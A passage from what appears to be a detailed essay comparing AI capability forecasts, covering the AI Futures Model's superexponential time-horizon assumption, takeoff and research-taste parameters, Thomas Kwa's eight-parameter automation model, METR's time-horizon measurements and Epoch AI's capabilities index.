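Kwa reported a much wider range in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), where the difficulty factor alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to pin the factor down, which is one reason he built a model without it. His 2049 is fifteen years later than Kokotajlo's 2034, though both assume exponential growth. Differences in the other parameters account for the gap, and the required horizon is an obvious candidate. Kwa called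 required horizons of both 3 years and 125 years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments and research taste the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years and said this was a large part of why his own figure was lower.

The size of the factor's effect therefore depends on a forecaster's other assumptions. The effect is largest for someone who thinks an Automated Coder needs a very long horizon, expects computing growth to slow around 2030, and puts the present doubling time at half a year or more.

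### The same factor and the length of takeoff

Using the slider on the model's website, Kwa found that the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was 2.7 years with the difficulty factor at 0.90 and more than four years at 1.00. This surprised him because he had understood that the model used time horizons only up to the Automated Coder. He wondered whether the factor also affected the later stages directly.

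Halstead suspected that the factor affected takeoff only by delaying its start. If so, any other parameter that caused the same delay should lengthen takeoff equally. He tested this by using different parameter settings to produce similar arrival dates.

| Settings changed | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty factor raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
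| Present doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Required horizon at its maximum, difficulty factor 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| As in the row above, with a doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

The takeoffs differ in length by at most two months, and the later ones are slightly longer. Doublings of the horizon keep getting easier in some of these runs and barely get easier in others, but this has no visible effect on takeoff length among runs with the same arrival date.

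Halstead attributed this to computing power growing more slowly by the time a late takeoff begins. The size of this effect can be estimated from Kwa's approximation of the model's computing projections, which he made for his own model. In that approximation, computing power doubles during 2030, and the yearly multiple then falls in a straight line to 1.25 in 2058. An eightfold increase takes about three years from the start of 2030 and about four from the start of 2040. An AI company that needs this increase to get from automated coding to superintelligence would therefore wait roughly a year longer if it started in 2040, a delay equal to most of the difference Kwa saw.

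Halstead cautioned that a higher requirement for the Automated Coder also flattens the automation curve, which changes how efficiently AI does each coding task when takeoff begins. He guessed that computing growth mattered more, but said it would take further work to check. His runs can't show which matters more, because all three horizon parameters affect takeoff through the same requirement. Two settings that give the same arrival date therefore have the same requirement and the same curve. In Kwa's summary of the equations, AI gets more efficient at a task the further effective compute has risen since AI first became able to do it. A flatter curve leaves more room for such gains before the Automated Coder arrives, so this effect should shorten a late takeoff.

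The test does support a limited conclusion about the model. Inherent superexponentiality affects takeoff only through the amount of effective compute required for the Automated Coder. Setting the factor to 1 makes takeoff about 50% longer, a modest change compared with the range of takeoff lengths in the model's simulations.

### What makes takeoff accelerate

That range depends mainly on research taste. The inputs that matter most for arrival and for takeoff overlap little, according to Kwa's notes on the model's sensitivity. The time until the Automated Coder is very sensitive to the difficulty factor, the current doubling time and the required horizon. The time from there to superintelligence is very sensitive to how much research taste AI gains with each doubling of effective compute.

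The model measures an AI's taste in choosing experiments in standard deviations above the median human researcher. Taste rises by the same number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of the experiments the AI chooses by the same factor. A company replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than the AI's, so its average taste rises slowly at first, while only the weakest researchers are being replaced, and faster once the AI chooses all the experiments.

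The builders ask whether improving taste could sustain acceleration by itself, with no further gains in coding and no additional chips. They call this a taste-only singularity. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The condition is then m > β, the same comparison that decided whether r was above 1 in AI 2027's takeoff forecast, and the doubling ratio of the research speed-up is

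2^(β/m − 1).

Lifland's median parameters give β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. Each doubling of software efficiency then improves taste by 19%, but the next doubling requires 24% more research effort, so it takes about 5% longer. Taste doubles after four software doublings, so each doubling of the research speed-up takes about 20% longer than the last, a ratio of 1.2. With these parameters, r is about 0.8.

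In the median case, takeoff does not accelerate through taste alone. The parameters are very uncertain, however, and the ratio is below 1 in 38% of the simulations. In 17% it is below 0.7, roughly AI 2027's median. AI 2027 used a similar figure for the gap in taste between top and median researchers, and the new model assumes that ideas get harder to find fairly slowly. Most of the change therefore comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at taste, which is based on how long AI took to pass through the human range on various other measures.

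Takeoff can be quick even with a doubling ratio above 1. With Lifland's parameters, 38% of simulated takeoffs from the superhuman coder to superintelligence are at least as fast as AI 2027's median, more than twice the share of simulations with a doubling ratio as low as AI 2027's. In the new model, growth in the supply of chips speeds up takeoff, and further coding automation also helps a little. The model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder and 43% within three. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI might also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

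Kwa questioned whether taste can grow this way far beyond the human range. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have research ideas about fifty times as good as the median researcher's (3.7³), and he had no idea whether that was realistic. One of the model's builders replied that it does include limits on taste. He also cited a survey of twelve people, whose answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as in the middle. The survey supports the rule for human researchers, but the fastest takeoffs depend on AI taste beyond the human range.

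None of this uses the difficulty factor, which appears in neither m nor β. Even so, early arrival and fast takeoff are linked in the simulations. Among runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a doubling ratio lower than AI 2027's median, compared with 17% of all runs. The builders give two reasons. Some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder, so the same draw produces an early arrival and a fast takeoff. The builders also made the model's inputs correlated, so runs with rapid improvement in coding tend to have rapid improvement in research taste. The post does not report how much each reason contributes to the difference.

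The assumed correlation is plausible because a training method that improves one skill may well improve the other. But the 35% isn't independent evidence that the two go together, because it partly results from that assumption. A forecaster who thinks coding improves quickly because its results are easy to check, and taste improves slowly because its results are not, would assume a weaker correlation or none.

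Kokotajlo himself doubts the link. He points out that a late takeoff would start with a large stock of chips, and that the first methods to cross the relevant thresholds would probably use computing power inefficiently, leaving much room for rapid improvement. His argument is about the size of the stock and Halstead's explanation is about its growth rate, so both could be right. In that case, a late takeoff would begin with a burst of software gains and slow down if it came to depend on new chips. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival, and he expected little new evidence on takeoff during 2026. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of particular parameters.

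### Why the new model's dates came out later

The AI Futures Model keeps the superexponential assumption from AI 2027's time-horizon model, so that assumption does not explain why the dates moved. With Lifland's median parameters, the older model puts the superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grow superexponentially and in September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The AI Futures Model puts it in December 2031, 5 years after the first date and 3.25 years after the second. The builders explain the five-year difference, because that comparison uses superexponential growth in both models.

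| Change from the AI 2027 model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as an input to software progress | 1 year |

The two years in the first row arise because the original AI 2027 model ignored diminishing returns to software research and gave AI too much influence in the period before the superhuman coder. Half of that excess influence came from the interpolation bug, and the rest came from the forecasters' choice of an optimistic interpolation method. In the second row, 0.6 years comes from actual 80% horizons having grown more slowly than the old median parameters predicted. The builders note that this leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at the 50% level.

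These corrections make inherent superexponentiality more important to the forecast. In the old model, replacing it with exponential growth delayed the median path by 20 months. In the new one, it delays Kokotajlo's median by five years. The comparison is loose because the two results use different people's parameters, but a longer delay makes sense. The old model's large research speed-up shortened the later part of any path, so extra doublings added little time. In the new model, AI speeds up research less and computing grows more slowly, so each doubling that the difficulty factor removes would have taken longer.

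### The forecast updates of 2026

The forecasters have revised their dates twice since the start of 2026, and neither revision lists a change to the difficulty factor. On 2 April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's revised task suite and added newly tested models. They had also shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months, to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

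The simplified calculation suggests that the shorter doubling time accounts for most of the time saved. With a factor of 0.9, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 reduces the time to reach a three-year horizon from 42 months to 30. Lowering the requirement to one year then saves less than two more months, compared with six on an exponential path.

A faster doubling time and a lower difficulty factor both bring the Automated Coder closer, but the first makes the trend steeper and the second makes it bend upward more. The April revision does only the first. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the reply to a question about future evidence was that a very obviously superexponential METR trend would mean much shorter timelines.

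The second revision, on 16 August, reduced the factor's role. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe two problems with using time horizons to set the Automated Coder's requirement. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. They therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, to which they give the most weight, extrapolates the coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work when they use AI.

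Their simple version of this method assumes that the amount by which the coding speed-up exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

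The forecasters still expect this trend to be somewhat superexponential, but they say that this matters much less here than with horizons. The effect is smaller because there are fewer doublings. If each of these 4.2 doublings took 10% less time than the last, the Automated Coder would arrive only three months earlier. The same 10% reduction per doubling would shorten the path from a half-hour horizon to a three-year one by almost three years.

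In the full model, the superexponential bend now comes from the automation curve. Once AI does half of all coding, each further doubling of speed roughly requires halving the share left to people. Because the curve has a ceiling above 100%, the human share reaches zero at a definite point, and each of the last halvings takes less growth in effective compute than the one before. If the share only approached zero, each halving would take about the same growth. Assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task therefore makes growth superexponential near the end, though the trend stays close to exponential until then.

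All three methods gave similar arrival dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, since a much lower coding speed-up or slower revenue growth would have made the methods disagree. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the methods share the rest of the model, including its projections of computing power. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland also saw the simple version's results before he set his parameters for the coding speed-up.

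In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved only slightly earlier. Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, got about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model. He lowered it to 60% because the model seemed overconfident. All three forecasts now assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that governments do not act to slow it. When a reader observed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predictions had not converged, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The forecasters said that OpenAI's Astra model had not influenced the August dates. As of 2 October, the AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines forecast.

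The August version of the model corrects an error related to the old worry about counting the same acceleration twice. The model had treated today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. Suppose effective compute would double three times in four months without AI but doubles 3.3 times with AI's help, and that horizons double once in the same period. Under the old method, a horizon doubling would require three doublings of effective compute, but the simulation would run at the faster actual pace, so horizons would double every 3.6 months instead of the observed four. AI Futures Project explains that the error grows as AI contributes more and makes the Automated Coder arrive too early.

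Two changes affect takeoff, in opposite directions. The model now simulates the training of the leading AI system, so a better algorithm helps only after the company has used it to train a system. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. But early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research persuaded Lifland that AI is gaining research taste faster than he had thought. He raised his estimate of that rate from 2.1 to 2.3, and of the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7 to 4. If the rest of the December formula stayed the same, these changes would lower his doubling ratio from 1.2 to about 1.07, still just short of self-sustaining acceleration. Kokotajlo also puts the advantage at 4 but thinks AI gains research taste faster, at a rate of 3. His estimates would give a ratio of about 0.9, which meets the condition for a taste-only singularity.

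## Kwa's model: a forecast without superexponential growth

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It uses neither time horizons nor the difficulty factor that gave Kwa a range of 2028 to 2049 for the arrival of the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model. It still forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development in 2032.

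Kwa starts from a rough estimate of how much of the work AI already does, rather than from time horizons, because nobody knows how to convert time horizons into work saved. METR (2026) explained that an AI with twice the horizon might need half as many human interventions, but its failures would probably be more complex and take people longer to fix. A proper conversion would require records of how long people spend prompting AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

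### Two equations and eight inputs

The first equation describes software progress. Let S be software efficiency, L the human research staff, C computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Then

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so as f rises, the same staff concentrate on fewer tasks. If AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining one gets ten times as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and with computing power, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

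The second equation gives the automated share as an S-shaped function of effective compute, C × S:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = v × ln(C × S / E),

where E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The left-hand side is the log-odds of automation, measured in logits. Starting from 50%, successive logits take the automated share to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. Each logit requires effective compute to grow by the same factor, e^(1/v).

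| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Automated share of AI research in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human research staff | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

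Kwa calls these values educated guesses, and the simulation draws the uncertain ones at random from their ranges. Across the range for 1/v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

Kwa deliberately favours later dates in three of his choices. First, he leaves out superexponential growth in time horizons and ties automation to effective compute through the S-curve alone. Second, he rules out full automation, so the share left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Third, he allows no substitution between tasks. However much AI does on its own tasks, people still have to do the rest, so at 99% automation the gain in labour is at most a hundredfold.

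Kwa sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at exactly 1, slightly above the AI Futures Model's 0.87. This favours earlier dates because neither input can then cap research output. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's note substituted a formula that allows bottlenecks and found that it delayed the result by perhaps two years, much less than the commenter had expected.

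### Fast growth without a singularity

The median simulation passes 99% automation in mid- or late 2032 (the note gives both). By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its present level, and in most runs software is at least a thousand times as efficient.

A calculation using the midpoints of Kwa's ranges gives a date close to his. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation is an increase of 5.1 logits. With 1/v at 2.85, this requires the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by 14.6. Software grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold, which adds 2.56 to the logarithm each year. At that rate, automation reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. Kwa's median is about a year later, mainly because growth in staff and chips slows after 2029.

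Effective compute grows exponentially in this calculation, and each logit of automation takes as long as the last. Once most of the work is automated, the share left to people falls tenfold about every two and a half years, from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. Exponential growth is enough to reach 99% automation soon because Kwa estimates that AI already does a substantial part of the work, and because effective compute is growing very fast.

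Most of the increase in research output comes from computing power. At the midpoints, computing power multiplies output about 110-fold by 2035, automation about threefold and hiring less than twofold, for a combined increase of about 600-fold. Automation contributes little because α is only about 0.2, so a hundredfold gain in labour makes research just 2.6 times as fast.

Software nevertheless grows subexponentially in the trajectories Kwa plots. At the midpoints, its doubling time lengthens from about five months in 2026 to eight or nine months by 2035, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than research output.

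The equations also show what a singularity would require. Near full automation, the labour gain 1/(1 − f) rises in proportion to (C × S)^v. If staff and chips stay fixed, the growth rate of software is then proportional to

S^(αv − β).

Software progress can keep accelerating on its own only if αv is greater than β. The largest αv in Kwa's ranges is 0.35/1.5, or about 0.23, and the smallest β is 0.3, so no run can meet the condition. The returns to research, r, are αv/β, which is at most 0.78 and about 0.11 at the midpoints. In runs with a low β, software progress can speed up for a few years while staff and chips grow quickly, but the acceleration can't continue without that growth.

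The two published copies of the note explain this differently. METR's copy states that superexponential growth is impossible in the model unless the inputs grow superexponentially. The LessWrong copy attributes the subexponential growth to the lack of research taste and to "certain parameter choices". The LessWrong explanation is more accurate, because the same equations with a β of 0.2 and the largest αv would produce a singularity.

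### A test of arrival dates only

Kwa's model has no separate quantity for research taste. He treats the early part of taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and ignores the superhuman taste that drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. He therefore presents the result as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, and says takeoff could be faster than his curves show if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. The smooth curves aren't evidence against a fast takeoff, because the model omits the main mechanism that would produce one. It also leaves out feedback from the wider economy.

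Kwa's model shows that a forecaster can drop the assumption of superexponential horizon growth and still expect largely automated research in the early 2030s. When Kwa published it, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, which included superexponential growth, was early 2032. The two forecasts agree only loosely, since automating 99% of AI research is a different milestone from building an AI that can replace a coding staff. Kwa also changed much more than the growth assumption, so the gap between his date and anyone else's doesn't measure that assumption's effect. Kokotajlo's comparison, in which switching to exponential growth moved his date from 2029 to 2034, isolates that effect better.

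### The exchange with Lifland

In the discussion under METR's note, Lifland welcomed a model built on the research speed-up but thought it gave an implausibly high probability that AI research would be 99% automated before 2040. He also doubted Kwa's claim that estimates of the speed-up give much tighter forecasts than time horizons do. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. Both thought speed-up data could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026.

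Kwa then argued that even rough guesses about the speed-up count against the 2049 case, in which the difficulty factor is 1 and horizons grow exponentially with effective compute. The AI Futures Model's website gave AI's help to coders at the start of 2026 as equivalent to having 1.6 times as many engineers. In Kwa's model, the labour gain is 1/(1 − f), so 1.6 corresponds to an automated share of 37.5%. He supposed that the share a year earlier was at most 20%. In logits, the change is

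ln(0.375/0.625) − ln(0.2/0.8) = −0.51 + 1.39 = 0.88.

By Kwa's figures, time horizons grew about eightfold and effective compute 45-fold over the same year. Reaching 95% automation, which he equates with nearly complete coding automation in Lifland's model, takes another 3.46 logits, or just under four more steps of that size. Kwa calculated that the time horizon would then be 14 years. Lifland's median requirement was a horizon of 125 years, so the Automated Coder would arrive before about 2045, earlier than the 2049 case implies.

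Slightly less than four eightfold increases multiply the horizon by about 3,600, so Kwa's 14-year horizon implies a starting horizon of nearly eight working hours. From the half-hour 80% horizon used earlier for the AI Futures Model, the same growth would reach only about eleven months, so on that measure Kwa's argument against a 125-year requirement is stronger than he made it.

Lifland replied that the 1.6 was out of date and should have been 1.8, and that the figure described extra engineers rather than faster ones. In his model, having 1.8 times as many engineers is equivalent to making them only √1.8, or about 1.34, times as fast. Kwa's figure also describes extra labour, so this didn't undermine the comparison. Lifland's more serious objection was that they had very little evidence about the present speed-up, the trend it follows, or whether an S-curve is the right shape. Kwa agreed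 that they needed better data.

### How much the uncertain inputs matter

Kwa names two main uncertainties, the pace of algorithmic progress and the relation between effective compute and the share of real tasks that AI can do. In the midpoint calculation, halving algorithmic progress from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year delays 99% automation by only about two years. The commenter who tested bottlenecks also removed algorithmic progress altogether, and the model still reached 99% by 2045 on computing power alone. The commenter concluded that the automation curve and the assumed growth of chips accounted for much of the result, and Kwa agreed that the curve's shape was very important.

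The date depends more on the steepness of that curve. At the initial pace, the midpoint path takes three years if 1/v is 1.5 and more than eight if it is 4.2. In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, 1/v and β have the largest effects, and 1/v alone pushes the date into 2036 only if it exceeds 3.6.

His reply to Lifland suggests a way to estimate the steepness by comparing the automated share in two years. The next table does this for several pairs of guesses, assuming that the logit of the automated share keeps rising at its 2025 rate.

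| Automated share, start of 2025 | Automated share, start of 2026 | Logits gained in 2025 | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.5% | 1.69 | early 2029 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 0.88 | late 2031 |
| 30% | 37.5% | 0.34 | early 2041 |
| 20% | 44% (Lifland's corrected figure) | 1.16 | early 2030 |

The first three rows differ only in whether AI's help at the start of 2025 was equivalent to having 1.11, 1.25 or 1.43 times as many staff. Their dates span twelve years, and nobody measured the multiplier precisely enough to choose between them. Kwa's assumption of at most 20% excludes the third row, but that is also a guess. This supports Lifland's doubt that speed-up estimates were already much more precise than horizon estimates.

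These dates don't depend on how fast effective compute grew in 2025. If it grew 45-fold, as in Kwa's reply, rather than 13-fold, as in his model, each logit of automation required more compute growth, but the number of logits per year is the same. Given good measurements of automation over time, the pace of algorithmic progress would matter mainly for predicting how much automation slows when growth in staff and chips slows. Kwa thought the model probably couldn't be properly tested on data from before 2026, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Kwa (2026) has since estimated that coding agents probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, which would favour a steep curve if the estimate holds up.

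Even a well-measured slope would describe only the early part of the curve. Kwa assumes the slope stays the same through the last tasks, so each logit of automation takes as many doublings of effective compute as it does now. If each logit above 90% took twice as many doublings, the midpoint path to 99% would take at least two and a half years longer. The AI Futures Project instead expects automation to get easier near the end. Its August update rejected a ceiling of exactly 100% as unrealistic, because people would then always be better than AI at some important coding tasks.

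## Measured capability trends: METR's time horizons and Epoch's index

Kwa's forecast doesn't use time horizons, but METR's measurements of them are still the longest record for checking whether doubling times are getting shorter. They show that progress sped up around 2024. It is much harder to tell whether it has kept speeding up since, because almost none of the test tasks are hard enough for the newest AI models.

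### From test runs to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded at it. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times.

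For each AI model, METR then fits the curve

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, as in Hilton's model, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is only a tenth.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fit a straight line. For twelve leading models released between 2019 and 2025, the line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too high, but the slope will barely change.

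The doubling time also affects a forecast more than the starting horizon does. If AI starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and that horizon doubles every 218 days, it reaches one month in 4.8 years. This would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the true doubling time were twice as long.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. The linear curve's poor fit is unsurprising, since horizons had grown from two seconds to about an hour. The hyperbola has a finite-time singularity, like von Foerster's population curve, so its poor fit is evidence against a single curve of that kind running through the whole period. But nearly all of those horizons were under an hour, and in Lifland's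 revised model most of the bend comes at longer horizons. The comparison also left out the many superexponential curves that bend more gently than a hyperbola. Kwa and colleagues expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually, because they accept the infinite-horizon argument.

### Three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, doubled the number that take eight hours or more, and estimated new horizons for 14 models. The doubling times below are in days.

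| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The top figure in the last column combines new estimates with old ones, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023.

The doubling time in the last column falls from over six months to under three. Because the three periods overlap, a single change of slope could produce this pattern without superexponential growth. If the horizon doubled every 200 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days in 2024 and 2025, with a new model each month, a line fitted to all the models since 2019 would give a doubling time of about 161 days. Starting in 2023 would give 105 days, and starting in 2024 would give 90. The figures fall because each later starting point leaves out more of the slow period.

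The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For models since 2023, changing the task suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new suite is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the doubling time falls by about a fifth after two doublings, so a change of suite can look like two doublings' worth of superexponential growth.

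A direct test of superexponential growth is whether doubling times have kept shrinking since the speed-up. In METR's January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, o3 121, GPT-5 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 320. Dividing the time between releases by the number of doublings gives about 50 days per doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, 137 from o3 to GPT-5 and 188 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. On these figures, growth slowed during 2025. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a little over two months after Opus 4.5, reached about twelve hours, more than twice Opus 4.5's horizon.

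These steps are too erratic to show whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (a ratio of 0.9). The time horizon doubled about 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. At that ratio, those doublings would have taken 12% less time than at a constant pace, a difference of less than half a doubling time. METR's interval for a single recent model often extends a full doubling in either direction. Some of that error is common to all the models and doesn't affect the slope, but the newest models also have errors of their own.

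METR found one such error in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest. When METR (2026) removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. A 20% drop is a third of a doubling, so the correction makes the recent doubling time only slightly longer, but it also removes a little of the upward bend at the end of the series.

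### One change of slope or continuing acceleration

If the slope changed only once, Kokotajlo suggests that the cause was reinforcement learning, which companies began to scale up from a low base in 2024. Kwa and colleagues had considered a similar cause in their original paper, writing that training models to take many steps towards a goal might give a one-time boost, although they thought it more likely to raise the growth rate. After a one-time boost, growth should fall back towards its old pace. If companies have found a faster method that keeps working, the new pace should hold. If growth is superexponential, it should keep getting faster.

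Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a second series for checking this. It combines results from many benchmarks into one ability score for each AI model. The best score began to rise faster around April 2024 and has since risen at a steady 14 to 16 points a year. So far this looks like the second case, with neither a return to the old pace nor any clear further acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the shape of the trend more formally on four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The WeirdML benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, used them to predict later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by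 their errors over the following six months.

The test uses the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth. Two of the other curves allow a break between straight lines. The remaining five accelerate smoothly, which for METR's data means superexponential growth. Only one of these five, a hyperbola, has a finite-time singularity.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

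This is better evidence for a single change of slope than the three doubling times, because Epoch tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. But it does not exclude superexponential growth. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. The six-month test also covers only about two doublings at the recent pace, too few to reveal a ratio of 0.9.

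WeirdML, the exception, fits Kokotajlo's explanation. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's restrictions are unlike anything recent training has focused on. If so, the speed-up may be much smaller in work whose results are hard to check, such as choosing research directions.

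### Whether longer tasks take less ability

A steady rise in ability would be compatible with inherent superexponentiality. If long tasks resemble one another as closely as Lifland thinks, time horizons could rise sharply while Epoch's index keeps rising linearly. Testing this requires a measure of progress other than the release date.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) use METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead fit a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty, while estimating each task's difficulty from the AI models' successes and failures. When tested on groups of tasks left out of the fit, their model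 predicted success better than a version of METR's formula on all twelve scores they calculated. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

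The general-skills argument also predicts a flat stretch, but at task lengths of a year or more. The stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that some doublings can take hardly any extra ability. A forecaster in 2024 who had seen only the tasks between 2 and 30 minutes might have been misled into expecting horizons to explode. Above half an hour, longer tasks become harder again at roughly the usual rate, with no second flat stretch up to the suite's limit of about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian add that this relationship is not guaranteed to hold for longer tasks, where the curve could turn flat or steep.

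The flat stretch probably did not cause the speed-up since 2024. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI model from its results on all the tasks, without converting the score into time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's graph is therefore nearly a graph of ability at its software tasks, and that ability has risen faster since 2024. This also explains why METR's series and Epoch's index look so alike. Both mainly track ability, so neither is a sensitive test of whether very long tasks are easier than their length suggests.

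Horizon growth can also be measured against compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, which would be a difficulty factor of 1 in the AI Futures Model. To check this, the note compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in training compute. If the factor were 0.9, a plot of the horizon against compute on logarithmic axes would curve upwards.

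A single slope accounts for 91% of the variation within the two families, and for 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. Any curvature is downward, with the largest models falling slightly below the line. Over the longer period from 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research computing and its models' time horizons both grew roughly exponentially, at nearly the same rate.

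These results favour a factor near 1 over the range they cover. Like Nguyen and Fithian's curve, they leave open what happens at horizons of weeks or years, so they can't settle the argument. Both model families date from 2024, and the note estimates most of their horizons from other benchmarks rather than measuring them on METR's tasks. It describes the evidence as consistent with its theory but not decisive. Still, the two studies together weaken the claim that the trend up to 2026 already shows longer tasks becoming easier to reach.

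### A curve that levels off

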